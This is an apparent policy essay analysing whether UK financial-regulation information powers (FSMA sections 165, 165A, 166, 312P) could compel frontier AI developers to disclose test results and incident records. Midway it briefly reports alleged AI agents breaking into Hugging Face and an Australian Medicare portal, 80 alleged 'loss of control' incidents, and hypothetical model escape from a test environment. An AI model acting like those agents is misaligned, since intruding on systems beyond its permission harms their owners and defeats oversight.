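# Section 165 of the UK Financial Services and Markets Act as a model for compelling disclosures from AI developers

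## What is section 165, and what gap in AI oversight might it fill?

Section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (FSMA), the UK's main statute on financial regulation, gives regulators a routine power to require banks, insurers and other financial firms to hand over information and documents. It matters to AI policy because the UK has no equivalent written for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests their models, but only when the developers agree.

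### The regulators and the firms they supervise

Two bodies carry out most financial regulation in the UK. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, monitors whether banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms are financially sound. Both regulate high-street banks, but only the FCA regulates small investment advisers. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* originally gave these jobs to a single Financial Services Authority, and Parliament split them in 2013.

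Taking deposits, writing insurance and managing other people's investments are "regulated activities", and anyone who carries them on as a business in the UK without permission or an exemption commits a crime. A firm with permission is called an "authorised person" (in law, "person" includes companies). The regulator then supervises the firm for as long as it stays in business. It reads the firm's figures, meets its managers and asks questions, and it can restrict or withdraw the permission if the answers are unsatisfactory.

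A firm that receives a section 165 notice already has a long relationship with the regulator. It has applied for authorisation, described its business and agreed to follow the regulator's rules. No AI developer is in that position, because nobody needs a licence to train or release a model in the UK.

### What the power does

In the version of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* in force on 1 April 2019, which has since been amended, section 165 lets either regulator send an authorised person a written notice requiring specified information or documents. The documents already exist, but the firm may have to compile the information. The notice sets a place for delivery and a deadline, which must be reasonable. The regulator may only ask for material "reasonably required" in connection with its functions, meaning the tasks and powers that statute gives it. For example, the FCA could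 ask a lender for a monthly count of complaints about one product and the minutes of the board meetings that discussed it. The section does not require the regulator to suspect wrongdoing or get a judge's approval first.

The FCA and the PRA have other ways of finding things out:

- Routine returns: firms file standard data at fixed intervals under the regulators' rules.
- Section 166: an outside expert, whom the Act calls a skilled person, examines some part of the firm and reports on it, at the firm's expense.
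- Section 167: a regulator with good reason appoints investigators to look into a firm's business, its conduct or its ownership.
- Section 168: a regulator appoints investigators because circumstances suggest a particular offence or breach, such as insider dealing.
- Section 169: a regulator investigates at the request of its counterpart abroad.

Firms also owe their regulators a standing duty of openness, under which they volunteer what the regulator would expect to hear.

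Section 165 lets a supervisor who has read something odd demand more information from a firm without accusing it of anything, and the firm cannot ignore the request. The other tools on the list do this badly. Routine returns cover only the questions that somebody thought of when designing the form. An expert's report takes more time and money, and a formal investigation signals to the firm (and often, eventually, to the market) that something may be seriously wrong.

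### Frontier AI: access by consent

AISI, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has no such instrument. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, calls AISI an internationally recognised centre of expertise and adds that it "is not a regulator". AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with the developers.

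Those agreements have produced substantial results. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in just over five hours with no human help, the first time AISI used the test. AISI ran the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting in attacks, which an ordinary customer could not do. It also said that its findings were a lower bound, because the models probably had capabilities it had not seen. A sceptic about legal powers could fairly ask what a statutory demand would have added.

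Developers can stop sharing their models with AISI. Hersey (2025) reported in *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* that, according to AISI's director in March 2025, no regulation makes developers share models before release, and they do so because they want to know about dangers in their own software. That motive is sensible, but it lasts only while a developer thinks the insight is worth the trouble, and it gives developers no reason to disclose facts they would rather keep to themselves. Voluntary sharing had already failed in 2024, when the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models for testing before deployment, as Rowe recounts in *MPs on AI*. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, contrary to what the companies had agreed at an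 international summit in November 2023.

In September 2026 the weak point was a foreign government. The White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), published the same day, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI confirmed part of the story in a letter that month, which The Indian Express later described. The institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, only organisations inside the US could use a model called Mythos 5.1.

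It is hard to establish how much access AISI lost beyond that one model. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Trump administration had "blocked" testing bodies outside the US, while other outlets described a request to the companies. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed any wider loss. The evidence that access was restored is also partly second-hand. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had withdrawn its request. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The December results on the two Astra models suggest that AISI has since kept its access to OpenAI's systems, at least.

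On this account, Washington both made the request and withdrew it. Narayan credited the result to the British government's conversations, but the government had no legal right it could invoke. He conceded as much when he said that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The bill that has not arrived

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised something firmer, "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme, promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Ministers later told MPs that they would soon consult on binding rules and would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee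 report*. Even that plan may have been weaker than it sounds, because a statutory footing does not by itself give a body the power to demand anything, and the stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers.

Two written answers from 2025 show the commitment weakening. In March, the minister Feryal Clark still promised legislation on the most powerful systems and a public consultation "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In July, an MP asked her whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. She offered none, and replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

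The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 then included no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, counted 37 bills in the speech. The one it highlighted for AI businesses would temporarily relax existing rules so that firms could test new products.

Pressure for legislation has since grown, but the law has not changed. The government has announced amendments to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill concerning the reporting of serious AI incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of mandatory incident reporting. The committee, which can only make recommendations, wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator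 separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, this regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit deployment.

Andy Burnham, Prime Minister since July, gave evidence to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He quoted a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes another line of the letter, that there is "no reliable evidence" current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham responded by setting up a Cabinet committee on AI and seeking a G20 agreement in 2027 under which developers would be open about what they know and report incidents quickly.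 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that he "has asked" the companies to be transparent. Two days before giving evidence, he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research. Under section 165, a bank supervisor with the same question could send a notice requiring an answer by a deadline.

### What could a legal demand add?

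A UK authority with a power modelled on section 165 could serve a frontier AI developer with a notice requiring specified information or documents by a reasonable date, for the purposes of a function Parliament had given the authority. This could give it information that the government now gets only with the developer's consent.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee names three things that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the public and company assessments of safety differ. An information power would help most with incidents, because people tend to write down what went wrong and a regulator can ask for those records. It is less likely to secure model access, because section 165 covers information and documents, whereas AISI's work consists of running the model. A regulator might have used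 a notice to get Anthropic's own test results for Mythos 5.1, but it would be a stretch to read "information" as including a working copy of the model. When the two sides have the same facts and still disagree about the risk, more disclosure will not settle the matter. That requires a power to restrict or stop, which the committee counts as a separate gap.

The more promising target is probably the large amount of information that developers have about their own systems and AISI cannot discover by testing. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they are allowed to see saved versions of models from partway through training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. One of the four, Apollo Research, will also get records of behaviour that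 OpenAI's systems flagged and of the interventions that followed. The agreements show that these records exist and that a company can share them with outsiders when it wants to. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed the terms, and none of the four is a public authority.

Such records might include incidents like those alleged in a California lawsuit. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI over the July 2026 episode in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He alleges that this was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may well dispute the number. In a supervised industry, a regulator could ask the firm for its incident log and form its own view well before a case reached court.

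A regulator cannot make a company disclose an incident the company has not noticed. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. A notice served in the first week would have produced an honest reply that left out the intrusion. This limits the section 165 model and is a reason to pair any such power with rules on what developers must monitor.

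Nobody prominent seems to have proposed section 165 itself as a template for AI, so the comparison is best treated as an analytical one. There have, however, been proposals for this general type of power. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and detailed case for licensing-style oversight, notes that regulators may need authority to request information, inspect sites and require audits. It also draws on financial law, but only to cite the EU's market abuse rules as a precedent for publishing the names of offenders. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has called for new powers and statutory underpinning for the regulators that deal with AI. The closest proposal based on financial regulation may be *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which designs an early-warning system for frontier AI and cites the work of international and American financial authorities on institutions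 whose failure could endanger the whole system. Macroprudential regulation concerns risks across an entire sector, whereas section 165 lets a regulator require information from a single company.

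## Who can be required to answer, and does that include AI developers?

Section 165 applies to financial firms, people with certain ties to those firms, and a few others, including anyone who sells a service to an insurer. Training AI models does not by itself bring a company within the section, so a frontier AI developer could receive a notice today only because of its dealings with finance. Other powers in the same Act cover more companies. Since July 2026, one of these powers has applied to the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all belong to groups that also develop AI models.

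### The recipients listed in section 165

The table lists who can be sent a notice under section 165 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as it stood in September 2019. Either the FCA or the PRA may send the notice, except where the table shows that only the FCA may.

| Recipient | How an AI developer might qualify |
|---|---|
| Authorised person | It obtains permission to give investment advice through a chatbot |
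| Former authorised person | It once had permission and gave it up |
| Member of an authorised person's group | It buys a regulated broker |
| Controller of an authorised person | It holds a large stake in a bank |
| Fellow member of a partnership with an authorised person | Unlikely in practice |
| Person listed in Part 1 of Schedule 15, such as an employee or agent of the authorised person | It acts as a financial firm's agent |
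| Operator, trustee or depositary of certain foreign investment funds open to UK investors (FCA only) | Unlikely in practice |
| Recognised investment exchange, or a person connected with one (FCA only) | It joins the same corporate group as an exchange |
| Provider of any service to an insurer or reinsurer | It sells an insurer access to its model |

The Act treats group members, controllers, fellow partners and the people in Schedule 15 as "connected" with the authorised person. Regulators need to be able to question them because the authorised person often lacks the relevant documents. A British bank may take instructions from a parent in New York, and the emails that explain a decision may be on the parent's servers. Past connections count if they existed "at any relevant time", so a parent that sold its bank last year can still receive a notice about the years it owned the bank.

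Section 421 of the Act defines "group" broadly. A firm's group includes its parent, its subsidiaries and its parent's other subsidiaries. It also includes any company in which one of them has a "participating interest", meaning a long-term shareholding that brings control or influence. A holding of 20% or more is presumed to be a participating interest. An AI developer that bought a small authorised broker would therefore expose itself and its sister companies to section 165 notices. The regulator could still demand only material reasonably required for its functions, so owning a broker would not give the FCA access to all of the developer's research.

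### Suppliers to insurers

The insurance category is probably the most likely to cover a frontier AI developer today. Regulations implementing Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers, added it to section 165 from 1 January 2016. It applies to a person who provides "any service" to an insurer, however minor, and the regulator doesn't have to show that a failure of the service would harm anyone.

Suppose Anthropic sells an insurer a model that reads medical reports and recommends whether to pay a claim. The wording of section 165 would allow the FCA to send Anthropic a notice asking how often the model misread reports in testing, what Anthropic told the insurer about those errors, and when. The FCA would have an obvious reason to ask, because it supervises how insurers treat people who make claims.

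If a bank bought the same model to assess loan applications, Anthropic would fall outside section 165, which has no equivalent category for suppliers to banks. It's hard to see a principle behind this difference, which seems to be a by-product of EU insurance law drafted in the 2000s without language models in mind.

How the insurer buys the model also matters. If it signs a contract with a cloud company that offers several developers' models, the cloud company clearly provides a service to the insurer. It is less clear that the developer does, since it may have no contract with the insurer and may not know that the insurer uses its model. It is also unclear whether either regulator has ever used this category against a technology company. The UK has been replacing its EU-derived insurance rules, so anyone relying on this category should check the current text.

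### Financial stability: section 165A

For other suppliers, the PRA has a separate power in section 165A, which Parliament added in June 2010, after the financial crisis. The PRA can use it to require information or documents from:

- people who own an interest in the assets of certain investment funds, or who manage those funds;
- anyone who provides a service to an authorised person;
- anyone whom the Treasury names or describes in an order;
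- people connected with any of the above.

An AI developer that supplies a bank directly provides a service to an authorised person. But the PRA can send such a supplier a notice only if it considers that the service, the way the supplier provides it, or a failure to provide it poses, or would be likely to pose, "a serious threat to the stability of ...". A model that screened payments for fraud at most of the large banks might meet this condition, because a sudden failure could force them all to stop or delay payments on the same day, but a model that helps bank staff draft emails would not.

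Once the supplier meets that condition, the PRA can require material that it considers is, or might be, relevant to the stability of one or more aspects of the financial system. This test is looser than section 165's "reasonably required" because it depends on the PRA's own view and possible relevance is enough.

Parliament attached safeguards to this power that section 165 lacks. The PRA must first warn the recipient in writing, give reasons, and allow a reasonable time for a response. It must then decide within a reasonable period whether to go ahead, and give reasons again in its final notice. It can skip the warning stage if it needs the material without delay. The PRA also had to publish a Treasury-approved policy on how it would use the power before it could use it. An AI developer would therefore have more procedural protection than a bank has under section 165. This seems fair, because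 the bank applied for permission and accepted supervision in return, whereas the developer only has a bank among its customers.

The Treasury's power to add recipients by order is, on paper, the closest thing in FSMA to a general information power over frontier AI developers. The Treasury can add people if it considers that their activities, or the way they carry them on, pose a serious threat to UK financial stability or are likely to, even if those people supply nothing to financial firms. It can also make an order to implement a recommendation from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole.

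So the Treasury could arguably prescribe companies that train models capable of breaking into bank networks. Both Houses of Parliament would normally have to approve a draft of the order first. In urgent cases, the Treasury could make the order immediately, but it would lapse unless both Houses approved it within 28 days, excluding longer parliamentary breaks. The PRA could then require the developers to provide, for example, results on how well a new model finds and exploits flaws in payment software.

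This would avoid the wait for an AI bill, but it would be awkward. The PRA's staff understand bank balance sheets, and they would supervise only the developers' answers. The PRA would also have to justify every question on financial stability grounds, so it could ask about a model that might help somebody attack a hospital only if the model might also help somebody attack a bank.

### Market abuse: a notice to any person

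Section 122B, in the part of FSMA on market abuse, lets the FCA address a notice to "a person", with no list of categories. Market abuse means insider dealing, unlawfully disclosing inside information, and manipulating markets. A broad class of recipients makes sense because anyone could be the culprit, including a banker, a printer who saw a takeover document, or a relative of the printer.

OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore receive such a notice even without any financial customers. For example, if a London-listed company's shares jumped the day before it announced a large contract with an AI developer, the FCA could ask the developer which of its employees knew about the deal. If someone used an AI agent to place suspicious trades, the FCA could ask the developer for records of what the agent did.

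However, the notice must serve the FCA's work on market abuse. The FCA could in principle send one to any frontier AI developer, but it could ask hardly anything about the safety of the developer's models. If Parliament let a regulator question such a broad range of people, it would not need to define "AI developer", but it would still have to decide what the regulator may ask about.

### Critical third parties

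Parliament wrote the regime for critical third parties with technology companies in mind. Banks that once ran their own data centres now rent much of their computing from a few cloud companies, so a fault at one supplier can disable many banks at once. Parliament responded in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which inserted sections 312L to 312W into FSMA with effect from 29 August 2023.

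Under section 312L of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as it stood in May 2024, the Treasury can designate a company that provides services to authorised firms, certain payment and electronic money firms, or the market's exchanges and clearing houses. It can do this only if it thinks a failure or disruption of those services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. It must consider how much essential activities depend on the services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them.

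The Treasury generally acts on recommendations from the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, but it can act without them. It must consult the three regulators and give the company time to object. The law firm Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* adds that the Treasury decides within three months after that period ends, and tells the company which of its services count as "material". More detailed rules apply to those services.

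Section 312P is the provision that brings in section 165. Three of its subsections do most of the work:

- Subsection (3) lets a regulator use "the powers conferred by section 165(1) and (3)" on a critical third party or a person connected with one. The Bank of England can do this in its own name, as well as the FCA and the PRA.
- Subsection (4) limits the subject matter. The material must be reasonably required for the regulator's functions under the critical third party chapter. The wider limit in section 165(4), which refers to functions under the whole Act, "does not apply".
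- Subsection (10) defines "connected". It includes past and present members of the company's group, its controllers, and the people in Part 1 of Schedule 15. Unlike section 165, it does not mention fellow partners.

Section 312P also lets the regulators commission expert reports, appoint investigators and apply for search warrants. In its guidance, the FCA (2025) confirms that it can require an expert report from a critical third party's group members and controllers as well as from the company itself.

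The UK often borrows section 165 in this way. The annotations to *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations* (2023), the part of FSMA that contains the section, record that regulations on payment services applied it with modifications. Other regulations have applied it to managers of alternative investment funds and to issuers of covered bonds (bonds backed by a pool of loans). When the UK starts to supervise a new kind of company, it can extend the existing information power and adjust its limits.

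### Which companies has the Treasury designated?

The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026, eighteen months after the regulators' rules for the regime came into force. The government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, named four cloud companies: Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. The Oracle company is British, the Microsoft and Google companies are Irish, and the Amazon company is from Luxembourg. The regime was designed to allow foreign companies to be designated, and the Bank of England notes that critical third parties may be outside the UK. This is a useful precedent for AI policy, since most frontier developers are also foreign.

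On 17 November 2026 the Treasury designated five more critical third parties, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The five are BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions and Form3 (Reuters, *Le Royaume-Uni désigne la plateforme Aladdin de BlackRock et Bloomberg*). BlackRock qualifies because of Aladdin, the investment management software it supplies to other institutions, and Form3 processes payments.

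None of the nine is itself a frontier AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all train AI models, but the Treasury designated the companies through which they sell cloud services.

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, published a report on AI in financial services. It recommended that the Treasury designate the AI and cloud providers it considered critical to the sector. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* adds that the committee wanted this done before the end of the year. By mid-November the Treasury had designated the large cloud providers but no specialist AI company. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that the committee welcomed the July designations and said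 the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grows.

The Treasury may have been right to wait before designating AI developers. If a bank gets its AI model through Amazon or Microsoft, the regulators already oversee the company most likely to interrupt the service. Many banks could also probably manage without their AI assistant for a day by working as they did in 2022. The case for designation will be much stronger once banks use a model to make decisions that their staff can no longer make quickly enough by hand. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that the government expects the number of designations to remain small, so an AI developer would probably have to become very important to banks before being designated.

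Even then, designation would depend on how much the financial sector relies on the developer, and very little on how dangerous its models are. Section 312L would not apply to a company that trained the most hazardous model in the world but sold it to no banks. Form3 qualifies because payments would stop without it, although it raises no concerns about losing control of a superhuman system.

### Could a regulator question Google DeepMind?

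Google Cloud EMEA is a critical third party. It belongs to the same corporate group, under Alphabet, as Google DeepMind, the London-based laboratory that develops the Gemini models. Suppose the Bank of England wants DeepMind's results from testing whether a new Gemini model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen.

DeepMind is an eligible recipient because section 312P covers members of the critical third party's group, and a group includes the other subsidiaries of a common parent. The Bank could address its notice to whichever Alphabet company held the test results, without designating that company or showing that DeepMind itself had any financial customers.

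The question would probably still fail, because the Bank would have to show that it reasonably required the results for its functions under the critical third party chapter. Those functions are mainly to make rules for the services that designated companies provide to finance, check that the companies follow the rules, and give directions. The results of a biological test don't show whether Google Cloud can keep a bank's systems running. The government's July announcement describes the regime even more narrowly, as oversight only of the systemic services that these companies sell to finance and not of their "wider operations".

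The best counter-argument comes from section 312N, which lets a regulator direct a critical third party to do, or stop doing, anything specified, if this appears necessary or expedient to advance one of the regulator's objectives. The wording does not mention services to finance. The Bank's objective is financial stability, which a pandemic would damage, so perhaps the Bank could ask for the test results to decide whether to direct Google Cloud to stop hosting the model. But the rest of the chapter is about keeping services to the financial sector going, so a court would probably read the power to give directions in that light and be sceptical of a central bank using it to regulate biological risks.

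Section 165A would give the PRA a slightly better chance of obtaining DeepMind's biological test results, because Google Cloud provides services to authorised firms and DeepMind is connected with it. The PRA would first have to conclude that a failure of Google Cloud's services posed a serious threat to financial stability. The Treasury's decision to designate the company would help support that conclusion. The PRA could then ask for anything it considered might be relevant to the stability of the financial system, and the section does not expressly require the information to concern the cloud service. But the PRA would still have to explain in writing why it needed the test results, and Google could challenge it in court for using a financial power for another purpose, probably successfully.

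Questions more closely related to the cloud service should succeed. If Google Cloud included a Gemini model in a service that banks depend on, a regulator could ask DeepMind how often the model fails, whether hidden instructions in a document can take control of it, and how much notice customers would get before DeepMind withdrew a version. It is less clear whether a regulator could require results on hacking. If DeepMind had found that a model could escape its test environment and get into other systems on Google's infrastructure, the regulators would have good reason to ask, because some of those systems may belong to banks. The regulator could require these cyber results but not DeepMind's biological results, even if the same team held both.

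The group definition may also bring in OpenAI. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, and the Act presumes a participating interest at 20%. If Microsoft's stake is still large enough, OpenAI counts as part of the same group as Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and is connected with a critical third party. Later share issues may have taken the stake below the threshold, and even if they haven't, the presumption can be challenged. OpenAI could also object to the subject of a question, as DeepMind could. But OpenAI might still have to answer questions about the services Microsoft provides to British banks, even though the Treasury has never designated it and Microsoft doesn't control it.

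### Asking the bank about its supplier

If a regulator cannot question an AI developer, it can still question the developer's customers. Banks, for example, are authorised persons, so section 165 clearly covers them. The regulator could ask a bank for its contract with the developer, the test results the bank saw before buying, every warning it has since received about faults, and its own record of the model's mistakes. A large bank may well have obtained more information from the developer than the public gets, because it would not have signed the contract otherwise.

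A bank cannot hand over information it never received. A developer has little reason to send a bank the results of its biological tests, and even less to describe a model that it uses only internally. The bank will also tend to repeat the developer's own account in its answers. If OpenAI told a bank that an incident was minor, the bank would usually have no way to check.

Regulators can use rules to improve what the banks know. Linklaters reports that from 2027 regulated firms will have to give the regulators more detailed information about the third parties they rely on. This information should show how many banks depend on each AI developer, and for what. The Treasury would need the same evidence before designating a developer.

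Section 166 provides a more direct method, under which an outside expert reports on some aspect of a firm. Anyone who provides or has provided services to the firm in relation to the matter under review must give the expert all the assistance they reasonably require. The regulator can seek an injunction to enforce this duty. So if the FCA commissioned a report on a bank's use of AI in lending, and the bank had started to reject far more applicants after a model update, the expert could ask the developer what had changed. The developer would have to help even if the Treasury had not designated it, nobody thought it a threat to financial stability, and its customer was a bank rather than an insurer.

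## What does "reasonably required" mean, and how have courts applied it?

Courts can enforce section 165's "reasonably required" test, but it is generous to the regulator. The regulator needs a sensible reason for wanting the material, connected to its functions under FSMA, but it does not have to show that the material is essential. The case law on related powers mostly favours the regulator, and there seems to be no reported case in which a court quashed a section 165 notice.

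### The words of the test

Section 165(4) of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, in its July 2024 text, requires the material to be "reasonably required in connection with" a regulator's exercise of "functions conferred on it by or under this Act". This wording has barely changed since the original Act, apart from an addition for the Bank of England.

The list of recipients has changed more. Since July 2021 the FCA has also been able to send a notice to anyone who provides, or has provided, a service to an "FCA investment firm" (broadly, an investment firm that the PRA does not supervise). An AI developer that sold its model to a small stockbroker could therefore receive one. The list still does not include suppliers to banks.

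"Required" means that the regulator needs the material for some purpose, so relevance alone is probably not enough. If a bank has already sent the FCA its complaint figures in a routine return, those figures are relevant to the FCA's work, but the FCA would struggle to explain why it requires a second copy.

Because the material need only be "reasonably" required, the regulator does not have to prove that its work would fail without it. The word probably also lets a court consider the burden on the firm, so a request that would occupy fifty staff for three months would need a better reason than one that takes an afternoon. No court seems to have ruled on either point under section 165, so this interpretation rests only on the ordinary meaning of the words.

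"In connection with" is a loose phrase, so the material does not have to lead directly to a decision about the firm that supplies it. If the FCA is considering a new rule on overdraft charges, it can ask ten banks what they charge now, even if it has no complaint against any of them. The Bank of England's older power over banks, in section 39 of the *Banking Act 1987*, covered information that the Bank might reasonably require "for the performance of its functions". That sounds slightly tighter, although it is hard to think of a request that only one of the two phrases would allow.

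The remaining words, "functions conferred on it by or under this Act", cover all of a regulator's work under FSMA, including licensing firms, making rules, supervising and imposing fines, because section 1 of the original Act used the same phrase to describe the whole of the Financial Services Authority's job. "By" refers to tasks in the Act itself, and "under" to tasks in orders and regulations that ministers make using the Act.

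The FCA's functions are its tasks, such as supervising a lender or writing a rule, while its objectives are what it is trying to achieve, such as consumer protection. Strictly, the FCA can't justify a notice just by saying that the answer would help to protect consumers, because it also has to connect the answer to one of its functions. It has so many functions that this requirement rarely matters to a bank.

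Tying the test to a regulator's functions could severely limit an AI regulator with a broad objective but few functions. If Parliament told a new body to reduce catastrophic risks from AI but gave it only the task of publishing guidance, a developer could argue that the body reasonably required only the information it needed to write the guidance.

The words "this Act" set the firmest limit in the subsection. Because of them, the UK has to extend section 165 when another law gives the FCA a function, as it did for payment services. The annotations to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* list more than twenty sets of regulations and orders that apply or modify Part XI, including measures on bank accounts under the Immigration Act 2014 and on proxy advisers, the firms that advise shareholders how to vote.

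### Collecting information for the Bank of England

Since 1 March 2017, a separate limb of subsection (4) has let the PRA, but not the FCA, demand material that the Bank of England reasonably requires for its functions in pursuit of its financial stability objective. That objective is to protect and enhance the stability of the UK financial system.

The limb is useful because the PRA's own work mostly concerns individual firms, while the Bank may need facts about a healthy firm to understand a danger elsewhere. If the Bank feared that a large hedge fund was about to collapse, for example, the PRA could ask every major lender how much the fund owed it, even if the lenders were all sound and gave the PRA no supervisory concern.

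The FCA and the PRA can apparently also collect information for each other. The main part of the "reasonably required" test refers to the functions of "either regulator", whereas the subsections on the form and verification of answers refer to "the regulator in question". On that wording, the FCA could ask a bank for something that only the PRA needed.

These arrangements are a good precedent for AI. AISI could remain a research body without powers of compulsion, while a separate regulator collected the information AISI needed. Parliament would first have to give AISI statutory functions, because a test of this type is meaningless unless the body seeking the information has a defined role.

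### Who decides what the regulator needs?

Section 165 doesn't make the regulator's own opinion the test, but other information powers do, at least in part. One is the power of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between financial firms and their customers. Under section 231 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, an ombudsman can demand from a party to a complaint only the information and documents that the ombudsman "considers necessary" for deciding it.

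| Provision | Who makes the demand | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Section 165(4) | FCA or PRA | Material is "reasonably required in connection with" a regulator's functions |
| Section 39, Banking Act 1987 | Bank of England (before FSMA) | Information the Bank "may reasonably require" for its functions |
| Section 171(3) | Investigator seeking documents from anyone | Investigator "reasonably considers" the documents relevant to the investigation |
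| Section 172(3) | Investigator seeking answers from an outsider | Investigator is "satisfied" that the demand is "necessary or expedient" |
| Section 231(3) | Ombudsman | Ombudsman "considers" the material necessary for deciding the complaint |

The ombudsman needs a stronger reason than a regulator to demand information, because "necessary" is a stricter test than "reasonably required". But the ombudsman is also the main judge of whether that test is met.

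Section 165 sets what lawyers call an objective test. The FCA must reasonably require the information it demands, and an official's honest but mistaken belief that it does is not a defence. If the FCA demanded a bank's entire fraud-detection manual, the bank could argue in court that the FCA did not reasonably require it, and the FCA would have to explain to the judge what it wanted the manual for. If an ombudsman demanded the same manual to settle a dispute over £400, the bank would instead have to show that no sensible ombudsman could have thought it necessary.

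The practical difference is smaller than this suggests. A judge knows much less than the FCA about how to supervise a bank, and will usually accept a sensible explanation. A court would also probably uphold any request within the range of reasonable views about how much information a supervisor should collect. Still, Parliament left the decision to the official in section 231, so it probably omitted "considers" from section 165 deliberately.

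An AI developer would have good reason to want an objective test of "reasonably required". If it feared that a British regulator might search through its research without a specific purpose, it could ask a judge to decide whether a question was related to the regulator's job.

### The Amro case: an American request for an accountant's files

The most useful judgment on FSMA's information powers is the Court of Appeal's *Financial Services Authority (FSA) & Ors v Amro International SA & Ors* (2010). The case arose from a New York lawsuit by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American markets regulator, against Andreas Badian and others. The SEC alleged that in 2001 they had driven down the share price of a company called Sedona by short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply.

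Badian worked for Rhino Advisors. One of Rhino's clients, Amro, had lent Sedona $2.5 million and could convert the debt into shares. The lower the share price fell, the more shares Amro would get. According to the SEC, the average price fell from $1.43 to $0.75 in March 2001.

On 24 July 2009, with about five weeks left to gather evidence, the SEC asked the Financial Services Authority (FSA) to obtain documents from Goodman Jones, a London accountancy firm that had worked for Amro. The SEC wanted everything the firm held on Rhino, Amro, another Rhino client called Creon, and a list of associated companies. The request covered ownership records, correspondence and bank statements from 2000 or earlier up to July 2009.

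The FSA had doubts, and on the Monday its staff telephoned the SEC. They asked why Creon was on the list when the SEC's published claim did not mention it, and why the period was so long when the conduct in question was before 2003. The SEC answered that Creon appeared to have taken part in the same kind of manipulation, and that under American law a pattern of similar conduct could help to prove a guilty mind.

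Goodman Jones would not hand the documents over voluntarily, because it owed its clients confidentiality. It suggested that the FSA use its statutory powers, and said it held some of the records and could produce them in time. The FSA could not use section 165, because Goodman Jones was not an authorised firm. So it appointed two of its lawyers as investigators under section 169, and on 4 August they served a notice to produce the documents. Goodman Jones queried the phrase "persons affiliated with them". A week later the FSA replaced it with the names of Badian, his brother and his father.

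Amro and Creon applied for judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body has acted lawfully. Mr Justice Collins heard the case urgently and, on 28 August, quashed both the appointment of the investigators and their notices. In return, Amro undertook to have Goodman Jones produce a much smaller set of documents, essentially those on the Sedona trading.

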